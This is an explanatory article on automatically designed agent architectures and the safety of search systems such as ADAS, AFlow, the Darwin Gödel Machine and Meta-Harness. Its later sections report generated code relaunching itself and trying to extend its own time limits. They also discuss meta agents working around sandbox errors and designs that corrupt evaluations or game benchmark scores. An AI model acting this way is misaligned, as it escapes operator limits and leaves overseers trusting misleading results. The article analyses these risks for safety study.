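# Safety properties of automatically designed agent architectures

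## What automatic agent design is

Automatic agent design is the use of a search program to write the software that turns a language model into an agent. An agent here is a system that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps. The model plans, uses tools such as a web search or a command line, reads the results, and continues until it has an answer. The language model is called the base model, and the design is everything around it: the prompts, the tools, and the code that controls what the model sees next and what happens to its output. Papers also use the terms scaffold, harness, workflow and agentic system to mean much the same as design.

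Engineers have mostly designed agents by hand. Since 2024, researchers have built systems that design them by trial and error. A language model writes the code for a new agent, an evaluation program runs that agent on a benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule), and the search keeps the designs that score well. The safety of this procedure depends on what the generated code does during the search, what kind of agent the search produces, and whether anyone would notice a fault in that agent.

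### One model under different designs

Take a yes-or-no question that a base model gets right 60% of the time. The simplest design sends the question once and returns the answer, so it is right 60% of the time too. Another design sends the same question three times, with enough randomness in the model's output for the answers to differ, and returns whichever answer came up at least twice. If the attempts are independent, the vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

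$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

A few lines of code that take a vote over several attempts by the same model can raise its accuracy by nearly five points without retraining. This method is called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), and with more votes it can raise accuracy much more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 56.5% for a single attempt and 74.4% for a vote over 40 attempts by the same model.

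Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model is right only 40% of the time, three votes reduce that to 35.2%. On a benchmark split evenly between questions the model gets right 90% of the time and questions it gets right 40% of the time, one attempt scores 65.0% on average, three votes score 66.2%, and five score 65.4%. The score falls towards 50% as more votes are added, because the model becomes almost certain to get the easy half right and the hard half wrong. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports this rise and fall in experiments and attributes it to the mix of easy and hard questions. So it is hard to tell which of two designs is better without running them.

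Other design changes alter what information reaches the model. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to search a collection of short articles twice to answer a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original design restated the question in its second search and never found the right article in 128 runs. An automatically improved design instead searched for the name from the first search. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

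Estimates of how much design affects performance vary. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three designs on the same general-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best and worst designs were 28 percentage points apart. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 4 to 6 points. The 28-point gap excludes runs flagged because of a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The plainest design also had different tools from the other two. Tools are part of an agent's design, but this difference makes it harder to tell what caused the gap.

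*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a larger difference on a coding benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one design and 34% under another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed a threefold gain on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compressing long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that a newer model scored 62.7% on those games under the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% under one that preserves reasoning between requests.

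However, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark where scores spanned only 4.9 points across five harnesses around one model, compared with 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. The choice of model still matters a great deal, often more than the harness design. But the design can matter enough that any score, including a safety measurement, should be attributed to the model and harness together.

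### The three parts of a search

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave the research area its name, usually shortened to ADAS, and split the problem into three parts.

The search space is the set of designs that the method can express. Some earlier methods changed only the wording of prompts, so they could never discover an agent with a different sequence of steps. Hu and colleagues let the search write Python code instead. Python can express any computation, so in theory the space contains every possible agent. (It therefore contains every possible unsafe agent as well, though that says nothing about how often a search will find one.)

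The search algorithm decides which designs to try. It has to balance refining its best design so far with trying new kinds of design, because it can get stuck if it only refines and wastes most of its budget if it only explores. In Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search, a language model called the meta agent reads an archive of earlier designs before writing each new one.

The evaluation function turns a candidate design into a score. Hu and colleagues write that it could measure "performance, cost, latency, or safety of agents", but they acknowledge that their experiments measure only performance. For future work, they suggest adding objectives such as cost, latency and robustness, but don't list safety among the examples. They separately call for research into safe versions of the method, and suggest borrowing from Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles.

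With GPT-3.5 as the base model, the best design from the search scored 53.4% on a set of multilingual math problems, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. A single attempt with step-by-step reasoning scored 28.0%, and a vote over several attempts scored 28.2%.

### The optimisation formula

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the goal of such a search in one line, which in a lighter notation reads:

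$$H^* = \arg\max_{H} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\tau, x) \mid M, H \,\right]$$

$H$ is a design (a harness, in the paper's terms), and $M$ is the base model, which stays fixed. A task $x$ comes from a distribution of tasks. Running the model inside the design produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of prompts, tool calls and outputs. Because model outputs are random, the same task can produce different trajectories. The reward function $r$ gives each trajectory a score. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and runs for a given model and design (the bar means "given"), and $\arg\max$ picks the design with the highest average score.

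Other papers use nearly the same definition. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for the workflow $W$ that maximises an evaluation function $G(W,T)$ on a task $T$. Its general definition lets the search choose the model as well, but in practice it fixes the model and searches over prompts and code. *HGM-Dual* (2026) splits the harness into prompts, tools and workflow and maximises the same kind of average. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds two conditions. The average cost of a run must stay under a budget, and a new design must pass an acceptance gate, which checks that the changed code runs and that the design does no worse than the starting one on held-out tasks.

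In Lee and colleagues' formula, only $r$ distinguishes a good design from a bad one. Suppose one agent fixes a bug, and another fixes the same bug but also deletes the user's backups. If $r$ depends only on whether the bug is fixed, the two designs get the same score. A safety condition could go into $r$, or into a constraint like the ones Shah and Kathrotia use, but someone has to specify it and find a way to measure it.

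The average in the formula also rewards a design for succeeding more often, even if it doesn't succeed on more kinds of task. On a legal benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that a small model with an optimised design beat a model from the same family six times its size by 16 points when each had one attempt per task. With 64 attempts per task, the larger model was ahead by 4 points, counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

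Nobody can compute the true average, because it covers every task the agent might meet. A search estimates it from a limited sample, called the search set, and uses the scores on those tasks to choose among designs. Researchers then test the winning design on a held-out set of tasks that the search did not use. Lee and colleagues hide the results on their held-out tasks from the meta agent. AFlow assigned 20% of the tasks to the search and 80% to the final test. The search then used only the tasks in that 20% whose scores varied widely across repeated runs of the starting template.

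The separation matters because choosing the best of many noisy scores favours lucky designs. In one of their experiments Hu and colleagues searched for 25 rounds with 20 questions in the search set and 60 in the held-out set. Imagine 25 designs that are all equally good, each with an independent 50% chance on each of 20 questions. Luck alone would typically put the top scorer above 70%. On fresh questions it would fall back to around 50%. (Hu and colleagues tested each design five times over to reduce the noise from the model's randomness, which helps, but 20 questions are still 20 questions.)

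### From ADAS to harness optimisation

ADAS appeared in August 2024, and AFlow followed in October with a more structured search. AFlow's designs improved on hand-written ones by an average of 5.7% across six benchmarks.

In Meta Agent Search, a fixed meta agent writes other agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) instead introduced a coding agent that rewrites its own code, producing new versions that can do the same. The premise is that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself. The base model stayed frozen, and the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

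Meta-Harness, released in March 2026, uses a full coding agent as its meta agent. This agent, called the proposer, can open the code, scores and run logs of every earlier candidate. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough to search these records themselves.

After that, new papers appeared monthly, mostly under the name "harness optimization". In *Self-Harness* (June 2026), a model proposes edits to its own harness while its weights and the evaluator stay fixed. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (July 2026) adapts designs so that small, cheap models can do the work. It reports that a weaker meta agent produced worse designs, even though its lower price allowed more rounds of search. *AutoSaddler* (August 2026) came next, followed by *Turbo Harness* (September 2026), which fits the harness to each task. Shah and Kathrotia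 list more than a dozen such systems, for uses from web search to robotics. They see three generations: harnesses that people tune by hand, programs that optimise prompts and workflows, and now harnesses whose running code the search can change.

### Three safety questions

"Is it safe?" could mean three different things here, and a reassuring answer to one of them leaves the other two open.

Running the search is risky even if the team discards every design, because the search executes code that a model has just written, often before anyone has read it. Hu and colleagues thought openly malicious code was highly unlikely with the models they used, but warned that generated code could still be destructive because of a model's incompetence or poor alignment. They ran the code in isolated containers.

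**Is the selected design safe to use?** This depends on how the agent behaves with real files, accounts and requests. Running the search in a container does not protect the people who later use the agent. The agent's behavior depends partly on its design. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), one model handled 93.6% of banking-conduct cases correctly under one harness and 82.1% under another. Of the four models compared, two showed a statistically significant effect of the harness, one showed a marginal effect, and one showed no sign of an effect.

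Two common measures of safety are the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an agent declines, and the attack success rate, which is the share that it carries out. They need not add up to 100%, because an agent can also try and fail. If it gets 200 harmful requests, declines 150, completes 30 and fails at 20, its refusal rate is 75% and its attack success rate is 15%. Both are informative only alongside a measure of usefulness, since an agent that declines every request scores perfectly on both.

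Both measures apply to the whole agent, and the voting example is relevant here too. Suppose a base model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. A design that asks three times and follows the majority refuses 97.2% of the time. A design that treats a refusal as a failed attempt and tries again, up to three attempts in all, refuses only 72.9% of the time. An engineer might add the retry rule just to recover from blank or broken answers.

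Hu and colleagues argue that designs written as code are easier to read, debug and audit than the numbers inside a neural network. They are partly right, since each design in Meta-Harness is a single Python file. But a typical run evaluates about 60 designs, and a single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of logs (a token is a word or part of one), so nobody will read everything. Reading the code also reveals much more about the instructions the agent gives the model than about how the model will respond.

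The usual test of an automatically found design is a held-out set of problems, which is meant to identify designs that scored well on the search set by luck. If both sets consist of mathematics problems, neither contains a harmful request, so a design could refuse half as many harmful requests as the hand-written design it started from without changing either score.

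## How the search writes, tests and keeps designs

Every system in this area repeatedly writes a design, scores it on the search set and adds the result to an archive. The systems differ in how much of an agent the meta agent may rewrite and how much of the archive it can see. Those two limits largely determine which faults a search can introduce and which of those faults appear in its records.

### Meta Agent Search

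Hu and colleagues gave their meta agent a framework of under 100 lines of Python that handles the routine work of querying the base model, such as assembling a prompt and asking for a reply in a set format. The meta agent only has to write one function, `forward`, which receives a task and returns an answer. This function can query the model any number of times, in any roles and with any instructions.

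The search starts from an archive of hand-written seed designs. For one experiment there were five: step-by-step reasoning, voting over several answers, self-refinement (the model criticises and revises its own answer), debate between several copies of the model, and a method that collects deliberately varied answers before choosing. Each iteration then goes like this:

1. The meta agent reads a description of the domain, the framework code, some examples of common coding mistakes, and the code and score of every design in the archive. Its prompt asks for an "interestingly new" agent.
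2. It explains its idea in words, gives the design a name, and writes the `forward` function.
3. It reviews its own work twice. The first review asks whether the design really differs from those in the archive and looks for bugs. The second goes through the common mistakes again.
4. The evaluator runs the code on the validation questions, which serve as the search set. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
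5. The design joins the archive with its score.

The algorithm never removes a design, so a poor one stays available and later designs can reuse parts of it. Hu and colleagues traced their best agent in that experiment to ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, which had not scored well when they first appeared.

That experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. Hu and colleagues used only easy puzzles, with grids of at most five by five squares. GPT-4 was the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 was the base model. This was the 25-round search mentioned earlier, which used 20 validation questions and 60 test questions, each repeated five times. The best agent solved 13.7% of the test questions, give or take 3.9 points, and the best seed design, voting, solved 8.0%, give or take 3.2. The two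 ranges overlap, and Hu and colleagues picked the top agents by their accuracy on the test questions, so the 13.7% partly reflects luck that a held-out set is meant to exclude.

The winning agent drafts five programs, keeps those that solve at least one of the example pairs, and collects feedback on each from four simulated reviewers. It then revises each program three times and makes a final choice among the best three. If all five drafts survive, this takes 41 calls to the base model for one puzzle, compared with five or six for voting. The search also kept a line of code that spoils much of the reviewers' feedback, because the code ran and scored well. Under the code comment "Avoid redundancy", that line splits the feedback into single words, drops the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the revision step receives a scrambled word list instead of advice.

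On four other benchmarks the search ran for 30 iterations. The best agent beat the strongest hand-written design by 14.4 points on multilingual mathematics and by 13.6 on reading comprehension. Its lead was smaller on general knowledge (3.7 points) and graduate-level science (3.0 points), where each score has a margin of error of about 3.2 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer many of those questions, and no arrangement of calls to the model can supply missing knowledge.

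### AFlow

AFlow, by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, restricts what the meta agent writes and organises the search as a tree. A workflow is a set of model calls joined by Python code that determines which call comes next. Each call has four settings, and the search changes only the prompt. The model, output format and temperature (the amount of randomness in the reply) stay fixed. The meta agent can also use operators, which are ready-made groups of calls for common jobs such as reviewing and revising an answer, voting over several answers, or running a program against tests.

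AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It grows a tree of options and mostly explores the branches that have done well so far. Each node is a complete workflow, and each branch is an edit to the workflow above it.

A round begins by choosing a workflow to edit. The candidates are the top scorers so far plus the blank template that the search started from. With $n$ candidates, the chance of choosing workflow $i$ is

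$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score and $s_{\max}$ is the best score among them. The first term gives every candidate an equal share and the second favours high scores, more steeply as $\alpha$ grows. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. If $\lambda$ were 0.2 and there were four candidates, even the worst would keep a 5% chance. This stops the search from committing too early to a workflow that got lucky.

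The meta agent then reads the chosen workflow, its score, and a record of earlier edits to it, including whether each one helped. It makes one change to the workflow. The evaluator runs the new version five times on the search set and averages the results. The outcome goes into the parent workflow's record to keep the meta agent from repeating a failed edit. The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the top scores stop improving.

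Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested AFlow on six coding, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. They reported that it outperformed hand-written designs and beat earlier automated methods by an average of 19.5%. On some tasks, a smaller model in an AFlow workflow beat GPT-4o at 4.55% of the cost.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent under test also writes the next design. Zhang and colleagues started with a single, deliberately simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files.

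Each iteration picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, so the search favours high-scoring agents that it has not yet explored much. No agent's chance reaches zero. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature that it lacks. It then receives that proposal as a programming task on its own code, and the modified code becomes the child agent.

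The search tests designs in stages to save money. Every child first gets 10 tasks, mainly to confirm that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, those that pass get 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a child agent in its archive if the child's code runs and it can still edit a codebase, whatever its score. Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps the search, and two ancestors of their best SWE-bench agent did score below their own parents. But the rule also lets an agent that has gamed its benchmark stay in the archive and produce children.

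After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent could view files by line range and replace exact strings of text. It also made several attempts at each task and used another model call to choose among them. Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent did all the rewriting, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the search kept only the latest working version, so one bad change held back all later versions.

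The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench was measured on tasks that the search itself used. Results on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, give some idea of how much this affects the score. The starting agent scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 14.2% on the full benchmark, while the selected agent scored 38.0% and 30.7%. The selected agent's score was therefore about seven points lower on the full benchmark, a difference of nearly a third of its apparent gain. Some of that difference could be chance, since 50 tasks is a small sample, but a drop is what we would expect when agents are selected on noisy scores.

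### Meta-Harness

Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, removes most of the search rules, including the formula for choosing a parent design and the fixed prompt containing the archive. The proposer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.6, searches the stored code, scores and execution traces with ordinary command-line tools and decides whether to patch an old design or write a new one. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per iteration.

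New candidates must pass a check that their code has the right interface. The evaluator then runs those that pass on the search set and stores everything in a new directory. When there are two objectives, such as accuracy and the amount of text the model has to read, the search tracks the Pareto front, meaning the designs that no other design beats on one objective while at least matching them on the other. Only designs on the front go on to the final test. The proposer gets short written instructions on how to inspect earlier runs and which files it may not modify.

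On text classification with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the selected design averaged 48.6% over three datasets. The best hand-designed system, ACE, averaged 40.9% and gave the model more than four times as much text as the selected design. Showing the model all the labelled examples scored 40.8% with about the same amount of text as the selected design. Compared with ACE, the selected design scored 16 points higher on predicting criminal charges and 9 points higher on diagnosing diseases from symptoms, but 2 points lower on a chemistry task. In the other two domains, Lee and colleagues report a 4.7-point average gain on olympiad-level mathematics problems, and first place among agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

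### What each search can change

| System | What the meta agent may write | What it can read | What stays fixed | What decides survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | The `forward` function, including prompts, roles, tool calls and control flow | Task description, framework code, the code and score of every earlier design, and error messages | Meta agent and its prompts, framework, questions and scoring; the base model by default | Every finished design stays in the archive; the score decides which one to use |
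| AFlow | Prompts and the Python code that joins model calls | The parent workflow, its score, and the record of earlier edits to it | Base model, temperature, output formats, operators, scoring | Only top scorers and the blank template can become parents; the best scorer wins |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own codebase, including its tools, prompts and workflow | Its own code and the logs of its benchmark runs | Base model, archive and parent-selection rules, benchmark | The child must run and still be able to edit code; its score affects its chance of becoming a parent |
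| Meta-Harness | One Python file covering prompts, retrieval, memory and control flow | Code, scores and full traces of every earlier candidate, but no test results | Base model, proposer, scoring, and the files that the instructions put off limits | The code must pass an interface check; designs on the Pareto front reach the final test |

The "stays fixed" column mixes strong and weak guarantees. In Meta Agent Search, for example, the base model is a default setting in the framework, and `forward` is ordinary Python that could call a different model. Written instructions not to edit certain files are also weaker than file permissions that prevent editing. A sandbox limits what the code can reach outside the experiment, but it doesn't by itself stop a design from altering something inside the experiment.

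In these experiments, the last column contains task scores, cost, and checks that the code works, but no measure of safety.

### Whether reading earlier designs helps

All four systems assume that a meta agent learns from its record. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this assumption on the four non-ARC benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used. It compared three versions that differed only in which designs the meta agent could see, with three runs of each. In the cumulative version, the meta agent saw every earlier design, as in Meta Agent Search. In the parallel version, it saw only the seven seed designs and none of the designs it had since produced. In the evolutionary version, it saw the seven best designs so far.

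| Held-out score | Best seed design | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Multilingual mathematics | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The method that Hu and colleagues proposed did worse on average than ignoring all previous discoveries. On mathematics it beat the best seed design by less than three points, compared with 14.4 in the original paper. El and colleagues conclude that choosing good parents makes the record useful. Their evolutionary version led on the search questions, but the parallel version had a slightly higher average on the held-out questions. With three runs per version, that difference is close to a tie. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing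 many designs and keeping the best one.

Hu and colleagues had already found a similar result in mathematics, where the best agent scored 67.5% when the search started with an empty archive and 53.4% when it started with hand-written designs. They suggest that the hand-written designs narrowed the range of ideas the meta agent tried. On the other three benchmarks, starting with hand-written designs gave better scores by smaller margins, so the difference in mathematics could also be ordinary variation between runs.

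Meta-Harness provides the best evidence that a search finds better designs when it can read full execution traces. Lee and colleagues ran their text-classification search with three levels of access to information about earlier candidates. With only code and scores, the best design reached 41.3%. With written summaries of the runs added, the best design reached 38.7%. With the full execution traces, the best design reached 56.7%, and even the median design, at 50.0%, beat the best from either of the other searches.

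These findings are compatible. The meta agents in El and colleagues' experiment learned from scores, which show that a design failed, whereas a trace can also show where it failed. Coding agents also improved a great deal between the two studies. If traces explain the different results, the searches that work best also give the meta agent the most detailed view of how the evaluation runs.

El and colleagues also looked at whether the designs in an archive succeed on different questions, which would let a system send each question to the design best suited to it. They found that the designs mostly succeeded on the same questions, especially in the evolutionary version. The parallel version covered the most questions overall.

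### What a search costs

A run of Meta Agent Search on ARC cost Hu and colleagues about $500, and a run on one of the other benchmarks cost about $300. Most of the money went on testing candidate designs. These are small sums for a company, but the resulting design can also be more expensive to use. In El and colleagues' experiments, the automatically found agents cost more per question on average than the hand-written ones, and those from the cumulative version cost the most.

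To compare the two, they used the cost per correct answer. Say a search costs $C_0$ and produces a design that costs $c_d$ per question and is right with probability $p_d$. The hand-written design costs $c_h$ and is right with probability $p_h$. After $n$ questions the new design has the lower cost per correct answer if

$$\frac{C_0 + n\,c_d}{n\,p_d} < \frac{c_h}{p_h} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \frac{C_0}{\frac{p_d}{p_h}\,c_h - c_d}$$

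as long as the denominator on the right is positive. Take a $300 search that raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, and a hand-written design that costs 1 cent per question. If the new design costs 1.1 cents, it breaks even after 300,000 questions. If it costs 1.2 cents, it never does, because it is 20% more accurate and also 20% more expensive.

El and colleagues found that the parallel version broke even at about 15,000 questions on reading comprehension and on general knowledge. In every other combination of benchmark and method, the hand-written design stayed cheaper per correct answer, however many questions were run.

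Cost per correct answer is a harsh measure of the searches. It suits cases where someone can spot a wrong answer and discard it, so the only loss is the money spent producing it. A hospital or a bank would pay a lot to raise accuracy from 60% to 72%, even if each correct answer cost more. Prices also change quickly. Hu and colleagues pointed out that a better model than GPT-3.5 was already available at less than a third of the price. A sounder conclusion is that searches scoring designs only on accuracy tend to find ones that make many calls.

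### Gains on other models and tasks

A design might score well because it's good, or because it fits the quirks of the tasks and model that the search used. Testing it on new tasks or with a different model helps to tell which.

Much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement carried over to other models and another benchmark. The agent it found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% on 200 SWE-bench tasks when Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the starting agent scored 19.0% with that model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent found on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one found on Polyglot itself. The agent found on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. So much of the gain may have carried over because better tools for viewing and editing files would help almost any coding agent.

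Meta Agent Search's designs had mixed results on new tasks and models. Its three best mathematics agents scored 64.5% to 69.5% on a different set of mathematics problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-written design. On the science questions, all three scored slightly below the best hand-written design. When Hu and colleagues moved three ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one beat plain self-refinement by nine points. The other two, including the one that had done best with GPT-3.5, roughly tied with self-refinement.

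In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (October 2026), Kim and colleagues tested a text-classification design from Meta-Harness on three new datasets, giving it labelled examples from each. With four attempts allowed per question, it scored 3 to 10 points lower than the simple starting design on all three. For one dataset, a set of customer queries to a bank, they could trace the failure to the design's code, which chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. One prompt allowed several labels at once, which suited the criminal cases in the search set, where a defendant can face several charges. The bank queries had a similar number of short labels, so the design used the same prompt for them, even though each query needed exactly one label. When a customer wrote that they needed a new card and lived in the United States, the design returned two labels and got no credit.

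### Reliability and reach

In that study, Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what kind of improvement a search produces. A higher score can mean that an agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already do sometimes, which they call elicitation, or that it succeeds on tasks it could never do before, which they call expansion.

Their tool for separating the two is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With $n$ recorded attempts at task $i$, of which $c_i$ succeeded, the estimate over $N$ tasks is

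$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the record are all failures. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time and a better design raises that to 90%. Pass@1 rises by 80 points, but pass@64 barely changes, because the old design already had a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If a design lets the model solve a task it could never solve before, both numbers rise.

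Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer, for 20 iterations with up to two candidates each. They then ran the starting and selected designs 64 or 128 times on every test task. They also ran the starting design with a larger model, or with the same model set to reason for longer.

On the criminal-charge task, the search raised a small model's pass@1 from 18.9% to 44.0%, but its pass@64 only from 53% to 56%. Of the 100 test cases, seven became solvable within 64 attempts and four stopped being solvable. The search mostly elicited ability the model already had, since 21 of the 25 points gained in pass@1 came from cases it could solve both before and after the search.

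Some of the other pass@64 figures deserve less weight. The diagnosis task has 22 possible answers, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 95% of the time. Both designs also scored about 95%. With that many attempts, a design can lose points just by answering more consistently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that both designs beat guessing by a wide margin with fewer attempts. The criminal-charge task is a better test because its answers are open-ended lists.

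Exact scoring rules can also distort the comparison. The standard scorer for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, gives no credit for "The player is a right-back for Liverpool" when the expected answer is "right-back". With this scorer, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The order reversed when Kim and colleagues accepted correct answers inside longer sentences. A search that uses the strict scorer can improve its results by making the agent's answers shorter.

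With the more lenient scorer, the optimised designs for the smaller model beat the larger model at a single attempt across all HotpotQA questions, but not on the hard ones. On hard questions, their pass@128 was 70.7% and 73.2%, compared with 70.7% for the starting design and 78.0% for the larger model. None of the 40 candidates from one search beat the larger model on hard questions at any number of attempts. A new search that concentrated on hard questions raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but did not change pass@128. The pass@128 figures would fit a set of just 41 hard questions, in which case the gap to the larger model is only two or three questions.

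The search also produced some expansion, mainly where the agent could act and then see the result. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone and web applications. On its hard tasks, the search raised pass@128 from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The same model matched the higher figure when it reasoned for longer. On HotpotQA with a different small model, the optimised design reached 89.0% at 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for the larger model. The *Blow Out* question is an example of expansion, because the original design never gave the model the right article.

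On present evidence, search mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, and adds to them when the new design gives the model information or actions it didn't have. Both are real gains for users, since most people ask once and can't pick the right answer out of 64. None of these experiments included harmful tasks, but if a search can turn occasional success into regular success, nothing built into it limits that effect to harmless tasks.

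## Running agent code that nobody has reviewed

A search must run a design to score it, so it runs bad designs as well as good ones. El and colleagues warn that such systems are difficult to audit or control when nobody checks them inside the loop.

### From text to running process

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent writes each candidate's `forward` function as source code in its reply. The search program extracts the code and defines the function in Python, and the evaluator calls it on the first validation question. Unless the code is confined, it can then do anything the operating system lets the search program do.

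The meta agent reviews its own code twice before the evaluator runs it, but neither of the review prompts that Hu and colleagues published includes a check for whether the code could do damage. The evaluator also runs each repaired version after a crash, so it can run up to six versions of a single candidate's code.

On ARC there is a second layer of unreviewed code, because the designs prompt the base model for a program that transforms the input grid into the answer grid, and then run that program. The winning design from that search tests up to five drafts and fifteen revisions before running its final program on the test grid, so one puzzle can involve 21 executions of code written by GPT-3.5, inside a design written by GPT-4.

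Suppose a researcher runs the search as an ordinary program on their own computer. A candidate could then reach all of the following:

| Within reach | Why a design might need it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files | To read tasks and save notes | The code deletes other work or reads private documents |
| Network | To call the base model or search the web | The code sends data out or contacts systems outside the experiment |
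| API keys (secret strings that identify and bill an account) | To call the base model | The code copies a key into a log or uses it for something else |
| Budget | Because each model call costs money | One puzzle uses up the money for the whole search |
| Installed packages | For mathematics, parsing or web access | The code relies on a package with a security flaw, or installs a malicious one |
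| The evaluator | Only to receive a task and return an answer | The code crashes it, damages its records or changes the score |

Nobody can remove all of this access, because every design needs to call the base model and spend money on those calls. A coding agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine also has to edit files and run commands.

### Errors, insecure code and deliberate action

Generated code can do a lot of damage by mistake. A design might save notes in a temporary folder and clear the folder after each puzzle, and an error in the folder's path would make it delete something else. A design that revises its answer until a critic approves will loop forever if the critic never does. Hu and colleagues' example of self-refinement stops after five rounds, but the limit is written into the design, so the meta agent could leave it out of the next one.

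Endless loops are expensive when each pass calls a model. At ten calls a second, a loop that runs for eight hours overnight makes 288,000 calls. That costs $288 at a tenth of a cent per call, and $14,400 at five cents.

HyperAgents is a self-modifying research system from 2026. Its documentation, hosted on Mintlify, lists several risks, including code that runs normally but breaks the evaluation or produces misleading scores. The search may then spend its remaining rounds building on a design that scored higher than it should have.

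The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues presented in August 2024, writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. It provided some early examples of the problems generated code can cause. In one run, its code kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. In another, it saved a copy of its model at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

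The edits to the time limit are weak evidence of bad intent, since a human programmer who saw a timeout error might well do the same. But they show why a limit shouldn't be set in code the model can edit. Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container with restricted internet access and a cap on storage.

Generated code can also do its job and still be insecure. For example, an agent might pass text from web pages to the command line, so anyone who writes a page it reads could run commands on the user's computer. If no page in the search set is hostile, the flaw doesn't affect the score, and the search doesn't select against it. The code may also request a package whose name the model made up. If an attacker has registered that name, the computer installs the attacker's code.

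A model may also deliberately write code to achieve something its operators did not ask for, such as finding the answers outside the experiment or keeping a copy of a key. This is harder to contain than an accident, because a capable model can try another route if one is blocked, while a mistaken file path stays the same however often the code runs.

The repair step in Meta Agent Search could lead the meta agent to look for a way around a sandbox. If the sandbox blocks an action, the code may crash with a permission error. The search then passes that error to the meta agent with a prompt to debug the code while keeping the same idea. The meta agent may drop the forbidden step, but the prompt gives it no reason to prefer that over a workaround. A safer search would treat permission errors separately and stop so that a person can review them.

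### The number of chances for something to go wrong

Hu and colleagues' ARC experiment gives a sense of the scale. The search produced 25 candidates and ran each on 20 validation questions, five times over:

$$25 \times 20 \times 5 = 2{,}500 \text{ runs}$$

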